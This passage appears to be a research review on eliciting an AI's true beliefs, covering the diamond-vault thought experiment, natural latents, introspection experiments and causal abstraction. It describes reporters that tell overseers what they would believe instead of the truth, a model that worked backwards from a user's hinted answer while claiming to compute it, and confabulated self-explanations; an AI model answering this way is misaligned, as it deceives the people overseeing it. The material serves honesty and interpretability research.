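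In the next case, an AI has built a strawberry from scratch. The case leaves open whether the object is really a strawberry, because the human concept doesn't settle which arrangements of atoms count. But if someone asks how it got onto the plate, "it grew on a strawberry plant" is clearly wrong, and "something beyond your understanding happened" is acceptable. If the AI built the plant too, the questioner can ask where the plant came from, and then where its seed came from. For an ordinary strawberry, these questions lead back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

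The case of miasma is less clear. The human overseers think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI represents viruses. Christiano and colleagues would never count a wrong answer here as a failure, because the human concept is too poor to support unambiguous statements. They would still prefer the reporter to say that miasma was present if ten guests caught flu at a party, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. The reporter should not blame miasma if someone poisoned the guests.

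I think that preference shows that there can be more than one acceptable translation. The AI believes that miasma was at the party if "miasma" means whatever causes such outbreaks, and believes that it wasn't if the word means foul air. Both readings fit how people used the word, and nothing inside the AI supports one over the other.

The last pair of cases concerns a man called Bob. In the first, he is asked for a random number and says "7", but tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice. The reporter may call the answer random, since people have no better explanation of such choices. In the second, he is asked for the capital of France and says "Paris", but a machine has replaced the relevant part of his brain and produced the word. People would explain this answer by saying that Bob remembers the fact, and it is clearly wrong for the reporter to repeat that explanation.

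### Is the narrower demand checkable?

It is easier to check than a demand for translation, because researchers don't need to map the model's concepts, such as fields, onto ours, such as chairs. They can stage two histories that produce the same footage, one with a hidden swap and one without, and give the predictor enough other information to tell them apart. The reporter fails if its answer is "nothing happened" both times. But this test, like the reporter's training scenes, can include only deceptions that people understand.

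The demand also doesn't specify what the ordinary history looks like inside a network. Christiano and colleagues come closest to a measurable condition in their list of signs that a model "knew" a better answer than the one it gave. Some feature of the model's computation should correlate robustly with the thing in question, and that correlation should be why the model gets a lower loss, including on the input at hand. They don't claim that these signs are necessary for knowledge, or that anyone knows how to test for them in an arbitrary case.

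Narrow elicitation can also miss manipulation. Suppose someone watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen with great skill, and five years later devotes their life to making paperclips. They can't see anything wrong in how they changed their mind, and the reporter may treat the advertisement's effect as noise. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with the versions of them who would have seen other advertisements. If almost all the other versions would dislike the paperclip outcome, the actual one is suspect. But they note that people might slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, in which case sanity would look like the anomaly.

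### When a convenient dictionary makes every answer true

Another objection to relying on translation comes from logic. A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns things or properties to its words. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. This model-theoretic truth is therefore easy to achieve, and training that rewards it may result in any interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the teacher's answers true.

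In a small constructed example, the predictor's state has two bits: $d$ is 1 if the diamond is present, and $t$ is 1 if someone has tampered with the camera. The teacher sees only the footage, and tampering fools them.

| Clip | $d$ | $t$ | Teacher: "Is the diamond safe?" | Teacher: "Is there tampering?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Plain theft | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Frozen picture, diamond stays | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
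| Frozen picture, diamond gone | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |

The intended dictionary translates "safe" as $d$ and "tampering" as $t$, which makes five of the eight answers true. Another dictionary translates "safe" as "$d$ or $t$" and "tampering" as a condition that never holds, which makes all eight true. A dictionary that makes every answer true always exists if every state is different, because $k$ states allow $2^k$ readings of each word. Removing the two clips that fool the teacher doesn't help much, because both dictionaries then make every remaining answer true.

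A reporter that uses the second dictionary contains no model of a person. It reads the predictor's internal bits and reports them accurately according to that dictionary, so it has the form of a translator, but its answers are as misleading as a human simulator's.

Real reporters have less freedom than this, because they would have to use one dictionary for thousands of words, and a penalty on complexity would rule out many strange readings. A reporter could avoid the single dictionary by working out what the teacher would say and then constructing a new interpretation for each question.

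One proposed remedy is to reward the reporter for interpreting the predictor as interpretability experts would. Trainers would ask it about specified pieces of the predictor, starting with small ones, and compare its answers with what experts conclude after applying all their tools. The experts would start early in the predictor's training and follow each concept from its first appearance. If the next batch of training data is about cats, they would know to look for a new cat circuit. This history could help establish what a concept refers to, just as the name "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846.

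This encourages the reporter to use the predictor's structure, which the teacher's answers about the diamond did not. But the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts make, and interpretability would have to improve a great deal before this could work. The original ambiguity also remains, because a reporter could learn to predict what an expert would say about a piece of network instead of learning to interpret it. The experts also need some reason to prefer one interpretation to another.

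### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in another's, whatever concepts the other agent uses.

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each latent has to account for everything that connects the two observables, a condition called mediation:

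$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

A latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas is roughly natural over two well-separated chunks of it. You can learn the temperature from either chunk, and once you know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other.

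The main theorem is that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob might use exactly when hers is natural. Given the value of Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. If Alice's latent is natural, both of these equal her latent, and a quantity independent of itself must be constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must then be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

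The result tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails), and then does it again. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the first batch's median. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out much of what the batches share. For example, a coin that lands heads 900 times in the first batch will probably land heads about 900 times in the second.

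#### How common are they?

Exact natural latents are fragile, because they require $X_1$ and $X_2$ to share some quantity perfectly and to be independent apart from it. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* examines two camera feeds of one room, modelled as Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below 1, no informative latent is exactly natural. A latent that explains all of the feeds' agreement must leave at least

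$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$$

bits that one feed can't supply and the other can. At $\rho=0.9$ this is 0.46 bits, and it approaches half a bit as the feeds become nearly identical. Accepting slightly less explanation reduces the cost quickly. In one case, leaving 7 per cent of the agreement unexplained cut the remainder by 40 per cent.

Some latents meet only a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy. For example, temperature may explain both a foggy mirror and goose pimples, though neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever such a latent exists, so does one that either observable alone nearly determines. They published a proof in August 2025, but it relied on an earlier result that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed to be wrong. Lorell (2025) acknowledged the error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the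 Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. A note on the original proof now points to a new one, from August 2026.

#### What the guarantee would mean for the vault

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the footage from two cameras in the vault. A natural latent over them has to be computable from either camera's footage alone. If a robber freezes both pictures and takes the diamond, the footage doesn't reveal the theft, so "the diamond is in the room" isn't natural over these observables. "The cameras show a diamond" is much closer to being natural, but the direct translator and the human simulator already agree about that. A commenter on *Natural Latents* argued more generally that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

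Mathematically, the observables can be something other than sensor readings. In the gas example, they are the microscopic states of the chunks, which nobody observes. Alice and Bob could use the physical states of two parts of the diamond, but both models would then need variables for those parts and would have to assign them the same probabilities. Friedl and colleagues made a similar assumption of shared variables in their theorems. For a predictor with unfamiliar concepts, somebody would first have to find those variables.

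Agreement about probabilities is a strong assumption too. The vault's owners want the predictor because it forecasts better than they do, so its probabilities must sometimes differ from theirs. Even approximate agreement isn't always enough, as Wentworth and Lorell themselves show in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. In their counterexample, a million random bits go into a channel and a million come out. If the channel works, the output copies the input, and the natural latent is the whole message. If it is broken, the output is unrelated to the input, and the natural latent is empty. Suppose Alice is almost sure the channel works and Bob is almost sure it doesn't, but each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$. About 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

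Commenters questioned whether agents trained on realistic data would differ in this way. Seeing the channel carry one message would settle the question for both Alice and Bob, so the problem seems most serious for events that neither has seen, such as a new method of tampering. Wentworth and Lorell can avoid it by assuming that both agents start from a prior over all computer programs, but there is no such guarantee for a trained network.

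Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function could be extremely complicated. Bob's latent could also be the raw footage, as in the proof, so the guarantee covers a network that stores pixels and has no concept of a diamond. The theorem therefore can't show that a network uses a concept, or which activations carry it. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity to pass information from its inputs to its predictions should tend to represent a natural latent, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. Researchers could test this by narrowing one layer of a predictor in stages and checking whether its natural latents are among the last things it loses.

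Wentworth and Lorell's paper contains no experiment on a trained network. It cites indirect evidence that concepts converge, including human-interpretable features inside networks and similar representations across different models. But those networks learned mostly from text and pictures that people made, which could explain the similarity without natural latents. In the discussion below *Natural Latents*, one of the authors warned that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused", and said the plan was to work out the core theory of agency first.

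## How must the belief cause the answer?

Even if researchers have found the activations that encode a model's belief about the diamond, and the belief translates neatly into English, the model's answer could still come from something other than that belief. Training may have left the model with a sentence that happens to match the belief.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a model's report about itself faithful if it accurately describes what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. The paper reserves "introspection" for reports that are both.

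A report can be faithful without being grounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". This is true, but the model says it because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. A network with a different architecture would presumably say the same after the same training. A report can also be grounded without being faithful. If kitchen scales always read 50 grams too heavy, the reading is wrong but still depends on what is in the pan.

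To check a report for accuracy, a researcher compares it with the facts. To check it for grounding, a researcher has to change the state $S$ and see whether the report $R$ changes with it:

$$R_{S=s}\;\neq\;R_{S=s'},$$

where $R_{S=s}$ is the report the model gives when someone sets the state to $s$.

Grounding matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue that a model can't memorise facts about itself for every situation. A model that has memorised "I am risk-seeking" may keep saying so in unfamiliar conditions that make it cautious, whereas a grounded report could change along with the behaviour.

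### Arithmetic and the explanations that came with it

In 2025, interpretability researchers traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku solved several arithmetic problems. They drew attribution graphs, which show the features active on a single prompt and how strongly each one promotes or suppresses the others and the output.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph showed |
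|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | It added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens | One path put the sum near 92 while another worked out that it ends in 5 |
| Square root of 0.64 | It took the square root of 64 | The same calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, with a suggested final answer of 4 | It calculated the cosine as 0.8 | It divided the suggested 4 by 5 |

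In the last problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the result by hand. The model worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would produce it. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", the output moved away from 0.8. When they tried other suggested answers, the model's written reasoning always arrived at the suggestion in the cosine problem, but in the square-root problem it kept computing 8 as the root of 64, despite some second-guessing.

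The model's explanation of 36 + 59 describes the method taught in schools, which the model did not use. The researchers think this happens because a model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which doesn't require its explanations to match its own circuits.

The square-root case comes closest to positive assurance. The graph contains the calculation that the model wrote down, and the answer didn't follow the hint. The evidence that the model invented its cosine is weaker, because attribution graphs miss part of the computation. For example, the model might have biased its guess using the fact that the cosine of a random number is often close to 1 or −1. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the user's hint. In all these cases the researchers had a good idea of what to look for, which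 an auditor often wouldn't.

### Preferences that a model was never trained to describe

Atkinson and colleagues wanted a test of grounding that works even if nobody can understand the report. They trained language models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is choosing a washing machine. Each character has a preference vector $p$ of five numbers between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product, such as its noise or price. The character's score for an option $x$ is

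$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,\frac{x_i-a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max}-a_i^{\min}},$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value for attribute $i$ and the two $a_i$ are the ends of that attribute's range. The model sees two options and learns to pick the one with the higher score. The training data never state the preference vector.

In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model how heavily it weights each attribute. They never train it on this question, and they draw the target preferences at random, so the model can't answer from common sense about washing machines. They then compare three vectors: the target preferences $p$, the preferences $\hat p$ that they infer from the model's choices, and the preferences $\tilde p$ that the model reports. Decision performance is the correlation between $\hat p$ and $p$, and faithfulness is the correlation between $\hat p$ and $\tilde p$. A model that has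 learned the wrong preferences but describes them correctly therefore counts as faithful.

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights fixed. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices:

| Checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
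|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe the preferences. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this.

#### Where the preferences are stored

To see what had changed between the two checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter's layers in sequence. The faithful checkpoint reacted five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one, so training had apparently moved the preferences to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the original model already has a mechanism for putting information into words, which can use the preferences only if they are available early enough.

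The researchers tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. When they trained an adapter on every layer, the model couldn't describe its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful, and it still chose well. Training only the later layers left faithfulness at about zero or below, so the number of trainable weights can't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that where the model stores its preferences affects how faithfully it reports them, because the researchers controlled where it could store them.

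The finding partly holds for another model family. A faithful version of Gemma-4-31B also stored preferences in early layers, but faithfulness did not lag behind the choices. In each Gemma run, either faithfulness and choices improved together or faithfulness stayed low.

#### Comparing the weights behind a choice and a report

For the main test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of very small adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same data, one on top of the faithful checkpoint and the other on top of the unfaithful one. The researchers kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well but one had faithfulness above 0.9 and the other below 0.3.

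They then used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They turned an adapter up gradually from zero to full strength and attributed the change in the model's predictions to each of the adapter's outputs. Doing this for choices gives one long vector, $a_{\text{choice}}$, and doing it for reports gives another, $a_{\text{report}}$. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

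$$\frac{a_{\text{choice}}\cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}}\rVert\,\lVert a_{\text{report}}\rVert}.$$

It is 1 if the same components matter in the same proportions for both tasks and near 0 if the two sets of contributions have little in common.

The faithful adapters averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The most important layer for reports was layer 38 in both groups. For choices, it was layer 38 in the faithful group and layer 49 in the unfaithful group.

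Attribution scores only approximate the effect of an intervention, so the researchers also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. This supports the claim that the faithful adapters use the same weights for both tasks.

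#### What the similarity score can't establish

Atkinson and colleagues stress that their method distinguishes groups of models and can't classify a single model. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.26 in the faithful group and 0.10 in the unfaithful one. If scores in both groups were normally distributed, a randomly chosen faithful adapter would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one about 82 per cent of the time, and roughly one faithful adapter in six would score below the unfaithful average. They regard a high score as sufficient evidence of faithfulness, but a low score as only weak evidence against it.

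Another weakness of the comparison is that every faithful adapter sits on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier checkpoint, so other differences between the checkpoints may contribute to the gap. Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint, which described some characters' preferences much better than others'. The correlation between attribution similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375, which the paper calls "a sign of life".

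The setting is also very simple, with linear preferences over five attributes. Researchers could validate the score because they knew the true preferences, but they don't know whether it would work on reports that no one can verify.

Some of the overlap between the groups may be informative. If the score measures grounding, an adapter with accurate reports and a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", a model that gives the right description through a mechanism unrelated to its choices and so can't be identified by accuracy alone.

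### Injecting a concept

A more direct test of grounding is to put a state into the model and ask about it. Lindsey did this with concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations on a prompt to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

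At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly, in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Lindsey requires introspection to be accurate and grounded, and the causal link must also be internal. A model doesn't qualify if it notices that it keeps mentioning bread and infers that something is wrong. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. Suppose someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that is now the most likely word. Asking whether it notices an unusual thought is a harder test, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself lead to "yes". Lindsey doesn't claim to have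 shown directly that the models represent their own states.

In another experiment, he wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into its activations before that word, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have a similar effect. The answer therefore depends on the model's earlier activations, as grounding requires. But the model's account is false, since it never chose the word.

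#### Detecting that something is there, but not what

Other researchers have found the detection result in more models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. The effect was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant, so they attribute it largely to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components, a "gate" and a "router", that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it says the injection occurred.

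Models are less reliable at identifying a concept than at detecting one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment in large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't tell which concept it was, and they often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". Such a model's report that something is there may be grounded even when its report that the thing is an apple isn't. The vault's owners need the model to identify what it detected, because a warning that something is odd wouldn't tell them whether the diamond is gone.

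*Don't Ask* (2026) reports a similar lack of specificity when a model rates one of its own states on a numerical scale. Steering the activations along emotional directions changes the ratings in the expected way, so the ratings depend on internal states. But they aren't specific to the state being rated, and asking the question disturbs that state. A test that changes only one state and measures only one rating would miss both problems.

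### When the intervention changes the report directly

An intervention can also produce an accurate report without the report depending on the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The intended causal chain is

$$\text{training}\to\text{risk-taking}\to\text{report},$$

but the same training data might have taught the model to take risks and, separately, to describe itself that way. The report would change when the behaviour changes, just as it would if it were grounded.

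Attribution similarity was designed for cases where accurate reports might not come from the preferences that drive choices. If training had stored Gregor Samsa's preferences twice, once for choosing and once for describing, his reports could still be accurate, but the two tasks would rely less on the same weights.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that concept injection was the only experiment to rule out bypassing. A vector for "all capitals" has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection, so they saw no way for it to produce the report "yes, I detect an injection" directly. A commenter proposed that an injected concept might incline a model to talk about the concept, and that claiming to detect an injection gives it an opportunity. Similarly, suppose a playwright will win a bet by working the word "aardvark" into a play. When a surgeon in the play stimulates a patient's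 brain and asks if the patient notices anything, the playwright has the patient answer "yes" so that the patient can then mention an aardvark.

Morris and Plunkett amended their post, and Lindsey ran a follow-up in which he told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept either way, but it still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. The commenter accepted this as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but wanted more experiments. In the same discussion, someone suggested asking the model about a named concept other than the injected one. If the model says "yes" only because that lets it mention the injected concept, this question should push it towards "no".

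Lindsey tested whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say "yes" more often. *Introspection or entropy?* applies a similar control to open-weight models, measuring how far an injection shifts a model towards "yes" on each kind of question. It concludes that current open-source models fail two conditions necessary for introspection. The evidence for Claude may therefore not extend to models that outside researchers can inspect.

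#### Training a report to follow the state

Training a model to report on itself can also cause bypassing. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal signals. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports led to bypassing because the models relied on other signals correlated with the right one. Altering the internal value and training the models to report the altered value made their reports more accurate, particularly on data unlike the training data.

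The result is relevant to training in the SmartVault, where answers alone can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Altering an internal value can create a training example on which the two differ, even if no one could stage a theft too subtle for people to notice. Designers could set the predictor's diamond variable to "gone", leave the footage unchanged, and reward the reporter for answering "gone". But they would have to find the diamond variable first, and training on the wrong variable would teach the reporter to reliably report that variable instead.

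### Could an outsider give the same report?

Some researchers think it isn't enough for a report to depend on the state it describes. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

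"Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI" proposes that an AI introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper calls this privileged self-access.

Their experiments tested whether models could judge their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when told to write a crazy sentence and "low" when told to write a factual one, whatever the true setting. In another experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no more accurately than other models did from the same text.

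This clearly shows that a model can seem to introspect by interpreting its own output, but it is weaker evidence about states inside the network. Software normally applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network gets information about the setting only from the words that follow. A belief about the diamond, by contrast, would be in the network's activations.

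The idea of privileged access helps show what the SmartVault's owners would gain from a reporter. A human simulator answers from footage that anyone can watch, so at best it saves them the trouble of watching. A direct translator could tell them something they could otherwise find only through a difficult search of the activations. But honesty doesn't require privileged access. If interpretability tools let outsiders read the same belief easily, the translator's answer would lose its advantage but be just as honest.

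### Which states are available for report?

Models don't put everything they compute into words, as the addition example shows. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states a model can report. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest runs automatically.

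The Jacobian lens identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures each activation's causal effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. It can therefore identify a concept even if the concept doesn't appear in the model's current output. The resulting set of representations is called the J-space.

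Anthropic's researchers report that models also use the J-space to reason silently. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation, but it lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions. Speaking fluently and recalling simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space.

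*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the findings, which place the workspace in a band of intermediate layers. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds, and the report changed during that time, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary therefore offers outside expertise, but it isn't an independent replication.

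The J-space is a plausible place to look for the step between belief and report in honest answering. Its contents affect both what a model says and how it reasons, and existing probes had tested use across several tasks less than any other standard for belief. However, the lens finds concepts, which are only part of a belief. It also selects states by how readily they become words, so it could easily pick up a human simulator's estimate of what a viewer would say. Knowledge that the predictor uses only in automatic processing might never enter the J-space, and in that case a reporter restricted to the J-space would leave it out.

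### Judging an explanation by its predictions

One can also judge an explanation by how well it predicts the network's behaviour, without looking inside the network. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to write reasoning that lets another model, the simulator, predict their answers to altered questions.

For example, a prompt might say that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the model answers B. The simulator reads the model's reasoning and predicts what it would answer without the professor's opinion. If the professor swayed the model, the reasoning should admit it. If not, the reasoning shouldn't claim that it did. For an original question $x_o$, reasoning $r_o$, answer $y_o$ and altered question $x_c$, the reasoning counts as faithful when

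$$g(x_o,r_o,y_o,x_c)=y_c,$$

where $g$ is the simulator and $y_c$ is the model's actual answer to the altered question.

When the reasoning is unfaithful, the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer. Training then encourages the successful rewrites and discourages the originals. On questions with added cues, this raised the monitor's score for detecting a cue's influence by about 35 points. The score is the geometric mean of how often the monitor detects real influence and how often it correctly finds none. With more varied changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points.

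The method has practical advantages over attribution similarity. It applies to individual pieces of reasoning, needs no access to activations, and worked on models with up to 235 billion parameters. But it measures only accuracy. A model could earn the reward by detecting a cue's influence as it happens, or by learning which kinds of cue usually change its answers and adding a statement that the cue influenced it. The rewritten examples can't have caused the answers they explain, since the model wrote them afterwards.

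The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer, such as a statement that a professor thinks B is wrong. This is easier to explain if the model had learned to mention certain kinds of cue than if it had learned to detect influence in general, though Hase and Potts's results don't show which happened.

### A human simulator's answer has an internal cause too

Almost all of these experiments concern reports about the model itself: its preferences, its injected "thoughts", or the influence of a hint. The owners of the SmartVault want a report about a diamond, which is easier in one respect. To pass Lindsey's test for introspection, a model must represent that it is in an internal state, not merely translate that state into language. A direct translator doesn't have to meet this requirement. It can turn the predictor's state into "the diamond is gone" without representing that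 it believes this.

The diamond case is harder in another respect. In the experiments, researchers created the state they asked about, so they knew what a grounded report should depend on. With the diamond, they have to find the right state inside the predictor. If they mistakenly pick the estimate of what a viewer would believe, a human simulator can pass, because its answer is grounded in that estimate. Grounding counts towards honesty only if the state that causes the answer is the model's belief about the diamond.

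Applying attribution similarity to the vault would raise the same difficulty. Researchers might compare the components that matter when the system answers questions with those that matter when it chooses actions, since a belief about the diamond should affect both. But this system chooses actions by predicting how people would rate the footage. A human simulator might therefore share many components with the part that chooses actions, and get a high score for reporting what people would think.

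The causal requirement has to mention both states. Let $b$ be the predictor's belief about the diamond, $v$ its estimate of the viewer's conclusion, and $R(b,v)$ the reporter's answer when the footage stays the same. An honest reporter should satisfy

$$R(\text{gone},v)\neq R(\text{present},v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(b,\text{gone})=R(b,\text{present})$$

for every $v$ in the first condition and every $b$ in the second. The inequality also has to run the right way, with "gone" producing the answer "gone". On an ordinary question about what the viewer thinks, the roles of $b$ and $v$ would be reversed. To run either test, researchers need to have located both states and be able to change one while holding the other fixed.

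## How can a stated computation be tested against a network?

Causal abstraction is a general framework for testing whether a network carries out a stated computation. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, specifies which parts of the network's state correspond to the algorithm's variables, and makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network. If their outputs keep agreeing, the algorithm is a coarser description of what the network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the theory as a foundation for interpretability research, whose goal it describes as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's known but opaque details.

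The framework supplies everything a usable specification needs: an algorithm that describes the computation, an alignment map that locates the algorithm's variables in the network, and matching changes that serve as a test that can fail.

### Swapping a value between two runs

The algorithm is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its parents, like a deterministic Bayes net. Suppose it adds three numbers by computing $k$, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), $k$ is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), $k$ is 9.

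An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, $k$ becomes 9 and the output becomes $9+3=12$. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by recording the activations that supposedly represent $k$ in the source run and writing them into the base run. If the network now outputs 12, this is evidence that those activations store the sum of the first two numbers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls the algorithm's output after the swap the "counterfactual label".

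One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of inputs. Write $H_{k\leftarrow x'}(x)$ for the algorithm's output on base $x$ with $k$ taken from source $x'$, and $N_{k\leftarrow x'}(x)$ for the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[H_{k\leftarrow x'}(x)=N_{k\leftarrow x'}(x)\big].$$

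Here $D$ is the set of pairs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually can't try every pair, so they estimate the score from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, seeks statistical estimates that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops sampling. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions the test should include.

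A network rarely represents a variable in its own separate set of neurons, so the alignment map $\phi$ converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent $k$. The researcher swaps those coordinates and converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, so $\phi$ must be invertible.

Researchers often find the map with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the approach to the language model Alpaca. Its claims, like all claims of this type, hold only relative to a particular alignment. Because the search optimizes for a match, a good fit is informative only if the search could have failed to find one.

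### Honest answering as an algorithm

The difference between the direct translator and the human simulator can be written in this format, as in the following constructed example. Let $W$ be the model's estimate of whether the diamond is present, $S$ what a viewer would think, and $A$ the answer. ($W$ and $S$ are $b$ and $v$ in the previous section.) Both algorithms compute $W$ and $S$ from the input, but the translator then sets $A=W$ and the simulator sets $A=S$.

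Take a quiet night as the base and an obvious burglary as the source. On the quiet night $W$ and $S$ are both "present", and in the burglary they are both "gone". The algorithms give these answers about the quiet night:

| Taken from the burglary | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Present | Present |
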